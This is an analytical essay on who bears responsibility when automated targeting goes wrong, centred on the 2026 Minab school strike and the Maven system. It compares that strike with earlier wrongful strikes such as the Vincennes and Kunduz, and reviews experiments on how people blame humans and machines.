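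The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post's satellite analysis dates the wall between school and base to 2015 and the separate entrances to early 2016 at the latest. Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Anyone who looked the place up could have known it was a school years before the war. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

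In 2019, at least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site and logged a remark about them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies targeting staff. Bloomberg's sources describe the remark as a comment on physical modifications, whereas an official who spoke to AP said the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because a note identifying a school should have prompted an immediate correction, while one about new walls could reasonably have waited. On either account, the analyst knew something was wrong but had no direct power to stop a strike, and no strike was planned for that day. The published accounts do not mention whether the analyst tried to reach the people who kept the main database or had an easy way to do so.

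The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database, which assigns each site a number and an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that responsibility for this site probably lay with either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. The same person thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the staff. Even so, the people responsible for the entry had more control than anyone later in the chain, because they could have learned what the building was and changed its classification, which would have taken it out of consideration before any war began.

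A separate "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and mosques might have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. His office was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff and the work stopped.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the *New York Times* found that targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, commercial images had already shown the pitch and the painted walls for months. The officials' images may have been older than reported or less detailed, or they may have shown the changes without anyone recognising a school. In the last case, the error could have been caught from the images, and the people who looked at them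 share more of the fault.

Early accounts differed on what the planners thought they were attacking. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and was unsure whether someone had mistaken the school for it. Bloomberg later reported that the entry still classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. This account deserves more weight because it comes from people inside the investigation.

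### From the database to the launch

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Centcom wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on its target list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

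That makes the school a nomination, but of a different sort from Lavender's. Lavender reportedly inferred from surveillance data that a man was a militant, whereas people had judged the school to be a military building years before Maven ranked it. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, since the site had probably been on a list already. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

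The software still had some influence because of what people thought it was doing. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, though it's unclear why. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, so the expectation was not absurd. In the formula's terms, they were counting on a reviewer with separate evidence, but Maven was using the same record as the other reviewers. Anyone who believed that Maven had compared the entry with recent intelligence had less reason to make that comparison themselves.

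Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into the system or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that staff who use tools like Maven often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

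After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This shows that the check was possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it before the strike. The case against Centcom's managers is stronger, because they were in a position to tell their staff what Maven did not check, though it is not publicly known whether they did.

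Maven also sped up the preparation of proposed target lists, which had once taken staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes. This figure covers preparing lists, not examining each site, so it does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The rate of attack, a thousand targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, does not show this either, because planners had chosen many of the targets long before. The Israeli army says the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying targets.

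When a site has been on file for years, it matters more whether anyone looked at it again before the attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours to confirm that they were legitimate. Albergotti's sources were describing common practice, not what they knew had happened at Minab. Three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been checked again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

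If a reviewer did look at the school that week, she had real power to stop the strike, because she could have flagged the site for further examination. Software would then have compared satellite photographs pixel by pixel to search for changes. This was the tool best suited to finding the error, but staff used it only after a person had noticed something odd, and Albergotti points out that reviewers who had only outdated information had little reason for suspicion. An internet search would also have found the school. Whether she was careless not to make one depends on how many sites she had, how long she had for each, and whether her superiors expected her to look beyond the file, none of which is public.

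Military lawyers also examine the target lists, and experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. A lawyer could therefore have prevented the strike, but only if someone had told her what the building was. A three-star commander or someone higher usually approves targets, according to The Washington Post, but in March it was unclear who had approved this one. That commander had the clearest authority to refuse and was probably the furthest from the evidence, but could still have asked when the older sites were last photographed. The launch crew presumably had coordinates and an order, but no view of the building.

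The civilian-harm specialists could have brought separate evidence. They map where civilians live and work, estimate who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. The review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

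Nobody knows whether such a review would have found the school. In the illustrative table, a reviewer with separate evidence halves the number of surviving errors, but that follows from the assumption that she catches half of them. One remaining specialist could not have examined more than 1,000 targets with much care. But she would not have needed certainty about a site to reduce the risk. The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, when schools in Iran are in session. If she had raised doubts and the commander still wanted the building destroyed, a night strike would probably have hit empty classrooms.

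At Minab, the people who could recognise a wrong target seem to have been different from those who could stop the strike. The analyst in 2019 recognised at least part of the problem but could not stop anything, and the lawyers and the commander, who could have stopped the strike, apparently did not know about it. The people who maintained the entry are the exception, because they could have done both.

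### Who has received the blame

In the days after the strike, much of the suspicion fell on AI. Maven incorporates Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth asking how much AI the military had used in the strikes.

Albergotti's article of 18 March for the news site Semafor blamed people instead. His sources, mostly unnamed former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed intelligence gatherers and analysts. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

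Albergotti is probably right that software could have caught the error if someone had given it recent photographs and told it to compare them. Palantir's later addition to Maven supports this. But he is describing a system the military could have built, and the one it was using recommended the school for attack. He also calls the changes in the imagery "subtle", which understates the addition of a football pitch and painted walls. And he says "thousands" of people were at fault, so many that it's hard to imagine any one of them having to answer for it.

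Bloomberg's officials later said that Centcom staff had relied too much on AI. This is compatible with Albergotti's claim, although it sounds like the opposite and headlines treated it as a finding against the technology. Saying that someone relied too much on a tool criticises the person and implies that she should have known its limits. The officials also blamed the rushed schedule, the poor intelligence and the staff cuts, and described an accumulation of small decisions with no single catastrophic one. One official, quoted in Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, said that they had been confident in their intelligence and had learned from Minab never to be too confident.

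This version is more convincing than "humans, not AI" because it explains how old data came to be used in a missile strike. But it comes from people inside the institution under investigation, and spreading the fault over many small decisions is comfortable for everyone who made one. Whoever compressed the schedule affected every target on the list, far more than a reviewer who skipped an internet search for one of them.

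The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran blamed the United States as a whole. It concluded that the country had not done everything feasible, as the law requires, to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. In its published findings, the mission did not say who within the chain should answer for the strike.

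President Trump denies that any American is responsible for the strike. In March he suggested Iran might have fired the Tomahawks itself. The Washington Post pointed out that only a handful of allied nations have the missile and that Iran does not. In the early summer he said he had not read the Pentagon's report, and added, "I don't think it was us." On 14 July he told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

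His own military had better information. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) recalls a Reuters report of 5 March that an initial internal investigation had found American forces likely responsible. Bloomberg's sources say that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours. The denial is therefore hard to believe, but it still affects accountability, because the government has no need to say who approved the strike if it will not say that it carried it out.

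Critics in Congress have mostly focused on the top of the chain of command. On 8 October, more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. They objected to the cuts in civilian-harm staff and wrote that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where Bryant had worked, had gone from over thirty people to seven (Rep. Crow's office, 2026). In November, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that covered the school strike along with many other matters (CBS News, *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*). Hegseth called the effort a "political spectacle". The House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*).

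The Pentagon's report stayed secret. The investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but in mid-October the Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers had told staff that they planned to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, but had not set a date.

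By early December, no outlet appears to have said that the report had been released or that anyone involved in the strike had been punished. Congress was still negotiating a defence bill, drafts of which would compel the Pentagon to hand over the report. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the talks as in their final stretch.

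### Whether the analysts are a moral crumple zone

Some people in the Minab chain seem to have had formal responsibility but limited control, like the operators in Elish's cases. If a reviewer looked at the site in the final days with only the old entry and old photographs, she could have stopped the strike but had little chance of knowing that she should. Her job would still make her formally responsible for the mistake. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told The Washington Post that catching mistakes which could kill civilians is "what targeteers are paid to do". He also said that there have to be checks and balances, but a reviewer cannot put those in place by herself.

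So far, blame has not been out of proportion to that control. The public does not know the name of any analyst or reviewer, and nobody has called for one to go to prison. Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti published the headline closest to those Elish discusses, clearing the technology and blaming the people who had worked with the data. But those people had built the lists, in some cases years earlier, and were not the last to touch the controls. Some of them also had plenty of opportunity to get the entry right.

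Blaming "analysts" in general is less fair than it could be, because it treats them as if they had all done the same thing. Whoever was responsible for updating the entry and had time to do it may deserve much of the blame. The analyst who logged the remark in 2019 had noticed what others missed, and deserves little or none unless there was an obvious way to pass it on. A reviewer in the final days deserves an amount somewhere between the two, depending on what information she had.

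The dispute over Maven could still produce a crumple zone. Palantir says it never undertook to find deficient intelligence, while some staff assumed the software would. If an officer signed for a target believing that Maven had checked the data, she took responsibility for a check that nobody made. Palantir could point to the division of work and the government could point to her signature, leaving her to explain her mistaken belief about the software. She would have a poor answer if her superiors had told her plainly that Maven did no such check, but most of the fault would be theirs if they had left her to guess.

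The Pentagon may already have disciplined someone quietly, since armed forces can damage a career without announcing it. Outsiders also can't see what the investigators' report recommends, so the absence of public blame doesn't mean that the investigators have been fair to the people lower down. If they recommend punishing the staff who checked the list that week, and say little about who was responsible for the entry or who ordered so many targets in so short a time, Minab will fit Elish's pattern closely. On the public evidence to early December 2026, it is a case of many hands in which nobody has yet had to answer for the strike.

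## Who was punished after earlier wrongful strikes

Devitt forecasts that society will punish operators while the people behind the systems answer for little. The Minab strike cannot yet serve as a test of this because the Pentagon has not released its findings, but investigators published at least part of what they found about five older incidents in which American forces fired. In three, the people who fired relied on a computerised air-defence system, and the military punished nobody. In the other two, a mistake passed through a long chain of people. The military sent letters of criticism to officers as senior as a general and tried one captain, who was acquitted.

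### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, collects radar and other sensor data and displays it to the crew. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and headed towards the ship. The captain learned of a possible threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire.

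The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the crew's actions from the ship's data tapes. One crew member picked up a military transponder code and labelled the contact as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The code had probably come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The device that read such codes covered one area until its operator moved it by hand, and he had left it on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the altitude on his console.

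Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew disregarded its altitude data. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected its identification of the aircraft as civilian, whereas Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this still required human judgement. The air-defence officer had some control because the correct altitude was available, though he had less than two minutes to look for it. The captain had also given him radio duties that made it harder to assess the contact himself, and had put an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. The large screens that senior officers watched could not show altitude.

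Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, recommended that the Navy reconsider the design of the screens and the code reader, but he also wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the design was good, just as certification didn't show this for the autopilot Elish describes.

Before the findings came out, leaks blamed the Vincennes crew. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, but that the blame had fallen on its operators instead. The Los Angeles Times' *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster* reported that investigators put most of the blame on one officer.

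The official outcome was milder. Fogarty recommended no discipline. General George Crist, the head of Centcom, sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure, a private criticism that would stay out of his file. Crowe advised against the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Carlucci did so because he believed no letter could be "non-punitive" after so much publicity. It identifies the officer as a lieutenant commander, a middle rank. It also says that Fogarty's panel had recommended the letter, but his signed report contradicts this.

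Crowe assigned principal responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner take off into a gunfight. Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Much as Elish would expect, the crew's mistakes became a large part of the explanation for the 290 deaths, and the technology kept its good reputation. However, no crew member was officially penalized.

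### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Their role was closer to a reviewer's, because the computer classified a contact and they decided whether to fire on it.

On 22 March a Patriot crew fired on a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Their system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry. The system's criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment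 was still on its way from the United States, so they saw less of the surrounding airspace than they should have. They also lacked one set of codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about.

The Patriot crew could have held their fire, and the board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew had very little to help them tell a real missile from a false one.

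Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 over central Iraq. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the people at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The batteries had detected the jet separately, but they used the same kind of system, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

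The crews were also looking for something very rare, so a system could be right about almost every aircraft and still be dangerous to obey. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in thirty days, compared with some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. At a hypothetical error rate of one friendly flight in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, the system would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

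No crew member faced discipline for either shootdown. Centcom found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 inquiry, a Centcom spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

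Officials mostly criticised machines and procedures. Centcom attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the failed British transponder. The British board cited the transponder too, along with the Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and crew training. The Defense Science Board criticised the poor performance of the friend-or-foe system, weak links between units and largely automatic operation, and recommended giving operators more control. None of these accounts reports a penalty for whoever had approved the criteria or the training.

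### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, including military officers from four countries and Kurdish representatives. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's investigative arm, describes in unusual detail both the mistake and the discipline that followed.

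The fighter pilots did not know that Black Hawks were in the area. They twice told the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs air traffic, that they could not identify their contacts electronically. Members of the crew knew about the Black Hawks but did not tell the pilots. The lead pilot then made a pass of three or four seconds and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. His wingman looked for two or three seconds, did not positively identify them, and failed to make this clear.

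The pilots had more control than the Patriot crews. The helicopters posed no threat, and standing orders required the pilots to report unknown aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who could have stopped the attack. "We should have taken another pass," the wingman said later. But their commanders had also failed to integrate Army helicopter flights with Air Force operations, and the daily flight order did not list the helicopters' flight times until after the shootdown.

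The Air Force investigated 14 officers. Ten received letters, ranging from mild counselling to formal reprimands, and three faced no action. The Air Force court-martialled only one, the captain who directed the AWACS controllers, and the court acquitted him.

Each mistake helped someone else's defence. An inquiry officer advised against charging the controllers with negligent homicide because the pilots' misidentification had come between the controllers' errors and the deaths. The wingman was charged with negligent homicide, but an investigating officer recommended dropping the charge because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered him, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the target. The lead pilot testified at the wingman's hearing with immunity that covered only that testimony, and he too received a letter of reprimand.

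Sixteen months after the shootdown, and six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff decided that several personnel files were too lenient. He added critical letters to seven of them, including those of two generals. He also barred the five lower-ranking officers (the two pilots and three from the AWACS) from flying or controlling aircraft for three years, or recommended keeping them out of such work. The most junior of the five was a second lieutenant at the time of the shootdown. The generals received no further penalty at that point, though the task force commander had earlier received a letter of admonition and lost his command.

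### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and the charity later raised the figure to 42. The crew believed they were attacking a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital.

Centcom's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the charity had supplied the hospital's correct coordinates and that staff had entered them in the no-strike database. The aircrew had no ready access to that database during the attack. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 in the morning, and from 2:19 the charity was telling American officials what was happening. The ground commander did not stop the attack until about 2:38. For those 19 minutes, as at Minab, the people who had the information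 lacked the power to stop the strike, but at Kunduz they were in contact with those who had it while the attack was under way.

Investigators named 16 people whose conduct might warrant discipline, including a two-star general, the gunship's crew and special forces soldiers, according to The Washington Times (2016). One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced a court-martial. The American commander in Afghanistan had concluded that some of them broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But he and the other senior commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed.

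A reprimand can stop an officer's promotion, so these penalties were not trivial. But Centcom (2016) withheld the names and did not match most penalties to particular posts, so the public cannot tell whether the general or the crew was punished more harshly.

| Incident | Operators' control | Contribution of system or organisation | Who was punished | Where the blame went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 (290 dead) | Some: correct altitude on the console, but very little time | Displays without altitude; overloaded officer | Nobody; letter to a lieutenant commander withdrawn | Crew errors and Iran; Aegis cleared |
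| Tornado, 2003 (2 dead) | Little: a minute to decide, poor communications | Broad criteria; training to trust the system; faulty transponder | Nobody | Machines and procedures |
| F/A-18, 2003 (1 dead) | Little: misleading agreement between units | Largely automatic operation; weak data links | Nobody | Operators' mistake, then system design |
| Black Hawks, 1994 (26 dead) | Considerable: time for another pass and a duty to report | Uncoordinated flights; unclear guidance | Ten letters, up to general; a captain tried and acquitted | Mostly junior and middle-ranking officers |
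| Kunduz, 2015 (up to 42 dead) | Some: right information, but not in the aircraft | No-strike list out of the crew's reach; equipment failures | 16 people, up to two-star general; no trials | Individuals, with process and equipment |

Wrongful strikes can end with penalties for junior or middle-ranking staff, with no penalty for anyone, or with blame on the machine. The last two often occur together, as they did in the Patriot cases. If investigators find that the equipment gave its operators wrong information, they have a reason to excuse the operators, and the equipment can't be punished. In the *Vincennes* case, however, officials cleared both the machine and the crew.

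### What investigators were asked to find out

These outcomes partly reflect each inquiry's terms of reference, which set what it must find out and determine whose conduct it examines. The British board had to find the causes of an accident. It listed eight contributory factors, and the published summary names none of the people responsible for them. The Defense Science Board had to assess the Patriot system's performance, so it found faults in the system.

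The Black Hawk case is the best comparison because the Air Force ran several inquiries into the same deaths. An accident board had 42 days to gather evidence and described a chain of failures that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the pilots. The board did not examine whether F-15 pilots in the operation had a discipline problem, and its rules did not require it to. Officials later told GAO that there was such a problem. A week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception. GAO thought that including such facts might have changed the discipline that followed, though not the board's conclusion about the cause.

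Two disciplinary inquiries then examined seven named officers each for possible offences. In one, a separate command investigated the AWACS crew and officers connected with them. It took new testimony, flew on an AWACS and watched simulated missions. This inquiry led to charges against five officers, 48 witnesses testified at their hearing, and the only trial followed. The other inquiry covered the two pilots and five senior members of the task force. It was less thorough, relying on the accident board's interviews and gathering no new evidence. It led to charges against three officers, and only the wingman's case reached a hearing, where the prosecution called one witness.

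The officer who ran the inquiry into the pilots commanded their squadron's wing. The general who appointed him headed the 17th Air Force, which had earlier turned down requests for an experienced F-15 pilot to join the task force's staff. GAO found no evidence of improper influence, but the Pentagon would not let it interview the officers who had made the decisions. Even if everyone acted honestly, the arrangement made the inquiry less likely to examine decisions higher up.

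Crist likewise chose Fogarty from his own headquarters staff to investigate a ship under his command. Crowe said the investigation had not focused on the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into those waters, and he defended that decision in a single paragraph. Those who made it therefore never had to explain it to the investigators.

An inquiry that is authorized to examine individuals may not lead to anyone's punishment. Fogarty named four officers as formal parties to his inquiry but recommended no discipline. An inquiry's terms of reference seem to affect who comes under suspicion more than how severely the military treats them.

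Investigators can also end up focusing on operators because the evidence covers their actions best. The *Vincennes* tapes recorded what people at individual consoles did, to the second, while no comparable record showed why designers had left altitude off the large screens. Software that nominates targets may make this imbalance worse. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* notes that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a model reached its output, although digital logs could help. If the logs record the reviewer's clicks but not how somebody chose the threshold, investigators will know far more about the reviewer's mistake than about anyone else's.

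### Scapegoating or impunity

In these five incidents, impunity was more common than scapegoating. Up to 361 people died, and no court convicted anyone. Three incidents ended without any official penalty. In the other two, the military mostly used administrative measures, some of them against generals. One officer in the Black Hawk case was punished under military law, but that punishment was also a letter of reprimand. The same case came closest to the prosecution of the Uber safety driver, since the AWACS captain stood trial and the wingman was charged with negligent homicide. But the court acquitted the captain, and the Air Force dropped the charge against the wingman.

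But when operators go unpunished, others are not necessarily punished instead. The second half of Devitt's forecast has proved more accurate than the first. In the published outcomes, no designer, manufacturer or official who chose a system's settings received a penalty. Some commanders were penalized after Kunduz and the Black Hawk shootdown, so the people who deploy forces do not always escape punishment.

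The military also seems to have punished people more for breaking rules than for having had control. Investigators found that the *Vincennes* captain and those who shot down the Tornado had acted within their rules, and none of them were punished. The F-15 pilots had failed to make a required report, and some of those involved at Kunduz had broken the rules of engagement. If this pattern holds, a reviewer whose commanders tell her to spend 20 seconds on each target could defend herself by saying that she did what they required. That would be bad for the people on the list, because nobody would be punished for following a poor procedure. However, investigators have discretion in judging whether someone broke a rule, and those inclined to be lenient may be more likely to find compliance.

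Another explanation for the lenience in the air-defence cases is that the crews believed a weapon or a fighter was coming at them or the forces beside them, and they had minutes at most to respond. Officials excused them largely for that reason. A reviewer at a desk, looking at a man's file or an old photograph of a building, faces no such danger, so her superiors might be less forgiving even if her evidence was no better than the crews'.

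Five cases cannot settle this. If the military punished operators after half of all wrongful attacks involving automation, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three such attacks in a row went unpunished. The two Patriot cases also came from the same war and the same command, so they are weaker evidence than two independent cases. All five cases were prominent enough for someone to investigate them and publish the findings, and American or allied personnel were among the dead in three of them. A strike that kills only foreign civilians may never get such an inquiry. None of the operators was approving targets nominated by an AI system.

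Undisclosed discipline could also change the count. After the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own jets, the Navy relieved the ship's captain in January 2025 but would not specify what other action it had taken, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A junior operator may have been punished more severely than the captain, or not at all. The same uncertainty applies to the earlier cases.

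Neta Crawford, a scholar of war whom Devitt discusses, argues that militaries usually explain disproportionate harm to civilians by blaming individuals rather than processes. The cases partly support her. The official account of Kunduz put human error first, and human error explained much of the *Vincennes* disaster, whereas the inquiries into the Patriot, which had killed allied airmen, focused on procedures and equipment. But two incidents with civilian victims are too few to establish the pattern. The military also changed its procedures after both. After Kunduz, for example, it began loading the no-strike list into aircraft before takeoff.

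Such changes may save more lives than punishing a reviewer would, if they last. In August 2021 the American military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed 10 civilians in a drone strike, and the Biden administration responded by building up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hegseth had dismantled most of those teams by the time of the Minab strike.

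## Whom people hold responsible in experiments

Senior officers decided who was punished in those five cases, and they had their own reasons to be lenient. Psychologists have put similar questions to people with nothing at stake. Some have asked members of the public whom they blame when a person and a machine make a mistake together, and others have asked soldiers how responsible they feel when a machine advises them. The two groups could easily disagree about the same strike, since a reviewer may feel that the software chose the target while everyone else thinks she did.

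### When a driver and a machine both miss the pedestrian

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver watched and could override. Either could be a person or a machine. In one version, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In another, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. Awad and colleagues combined these two ratings because they hardly differed. They also combined the ratings of the machine and the company behind it.

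When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 people, a driver who had done nothing wrong received about 20 points of blame, and one solely at fault received more than 80.

When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the person. In the second study, 382 people judged cars with shared control, including the arrangement closest to a reviewer's, in which a machine drives and a person monitors it. The published regression gives the person about 70 points of blame and the machine about 60. A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake with nobody monitoring it received about 76. Adding a person who failed to step in therefore reduced the blame for the machine and its maker by about 16 points.

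This comes close to measuring what Elish describes, but her metaphor suggests that blame passes from the machine to the human, and the data don't show that. Awad and colleagues attribute the difference to a fall in blame for the machine, with no matching rise for the person. Observers can excuse the software company without blaming the reviewer more, and she may still receive the most blame.

Every wrong strike that follows a sign-off involves two mistakes, one by the software that nominated the target and one by the reviewer who approved it. Participants fully blamed the machine when it drove alone or overrode a person who was right, and neither happens when a person has to approve each target. If people judge strikes as they judge crashes, requiring a sign-off protects the software's maker from blame even when the review prevents few errors.

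In the third study, the human and machine drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. When both made the worse choice, participants blamed them about equally. Deciding how many civilian deaths a target is worth resembles that dilemma more than it resembles failing to notice a pedestrian, so software that recommended a strike expected to kill civilians might escape less of the blame.

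Awad and colleagues think a real crash supports their findings. In May 2016, in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, neither the car nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. The press focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but the rumour turned out to have no evidence behind it. One crash is weak evidence, though. The experiments varied who was driving, but not how much the monitoring driver could see or how long she had to react. They therefore can't show whether people would blame her less if she had little control, which is an important question for reviewers.

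### A war crime with and without a human pilot

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) gave 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) a story in which a General Smith sent an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot bombed a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human, and for others it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

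Kneer and Christen report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one (d = 0.89), though the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI (d = 0.65), and this effect was similar in all three countries. The average rating for the pilot and the general together barely changed (d = 0.16, not statistically significant).

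The paper's conclusion at one point describes humans higher in the chain as partly excused when they work with an AI, but participants rated the general more responsible when he worked with one. They did rate him less responsible than a human pilot, which may be what Kneer and Christen meant.

When no person was at the controls, people placed more responsibility higher up the chain of command. This suggests that a human pilot shields the general from blame, and a reviewer might likewise shield a commander who relies on her check. But the AI in the story chose its own target without anyone's approval. The bombing was also deliberate, whereas a reviewer who approves a wrong nomination has usually made a mistake, so people may judge her less harshly than they judge a pilot who kills soldiers trying to surrender.

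The study partly tested what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap. He argues that people want to hold somebody responsible for a harm even when nobody can fairly be held responsible, so they may pick an unsuitable person. That would explain how a moral crumple zone could form where there is a true responsibility gap. The steady total fits his idea, since participants could have given everyone in the AI version low ratings but did not. Alternatively, they may have sincerely thought the general deserved more blame for sending a machine like that.

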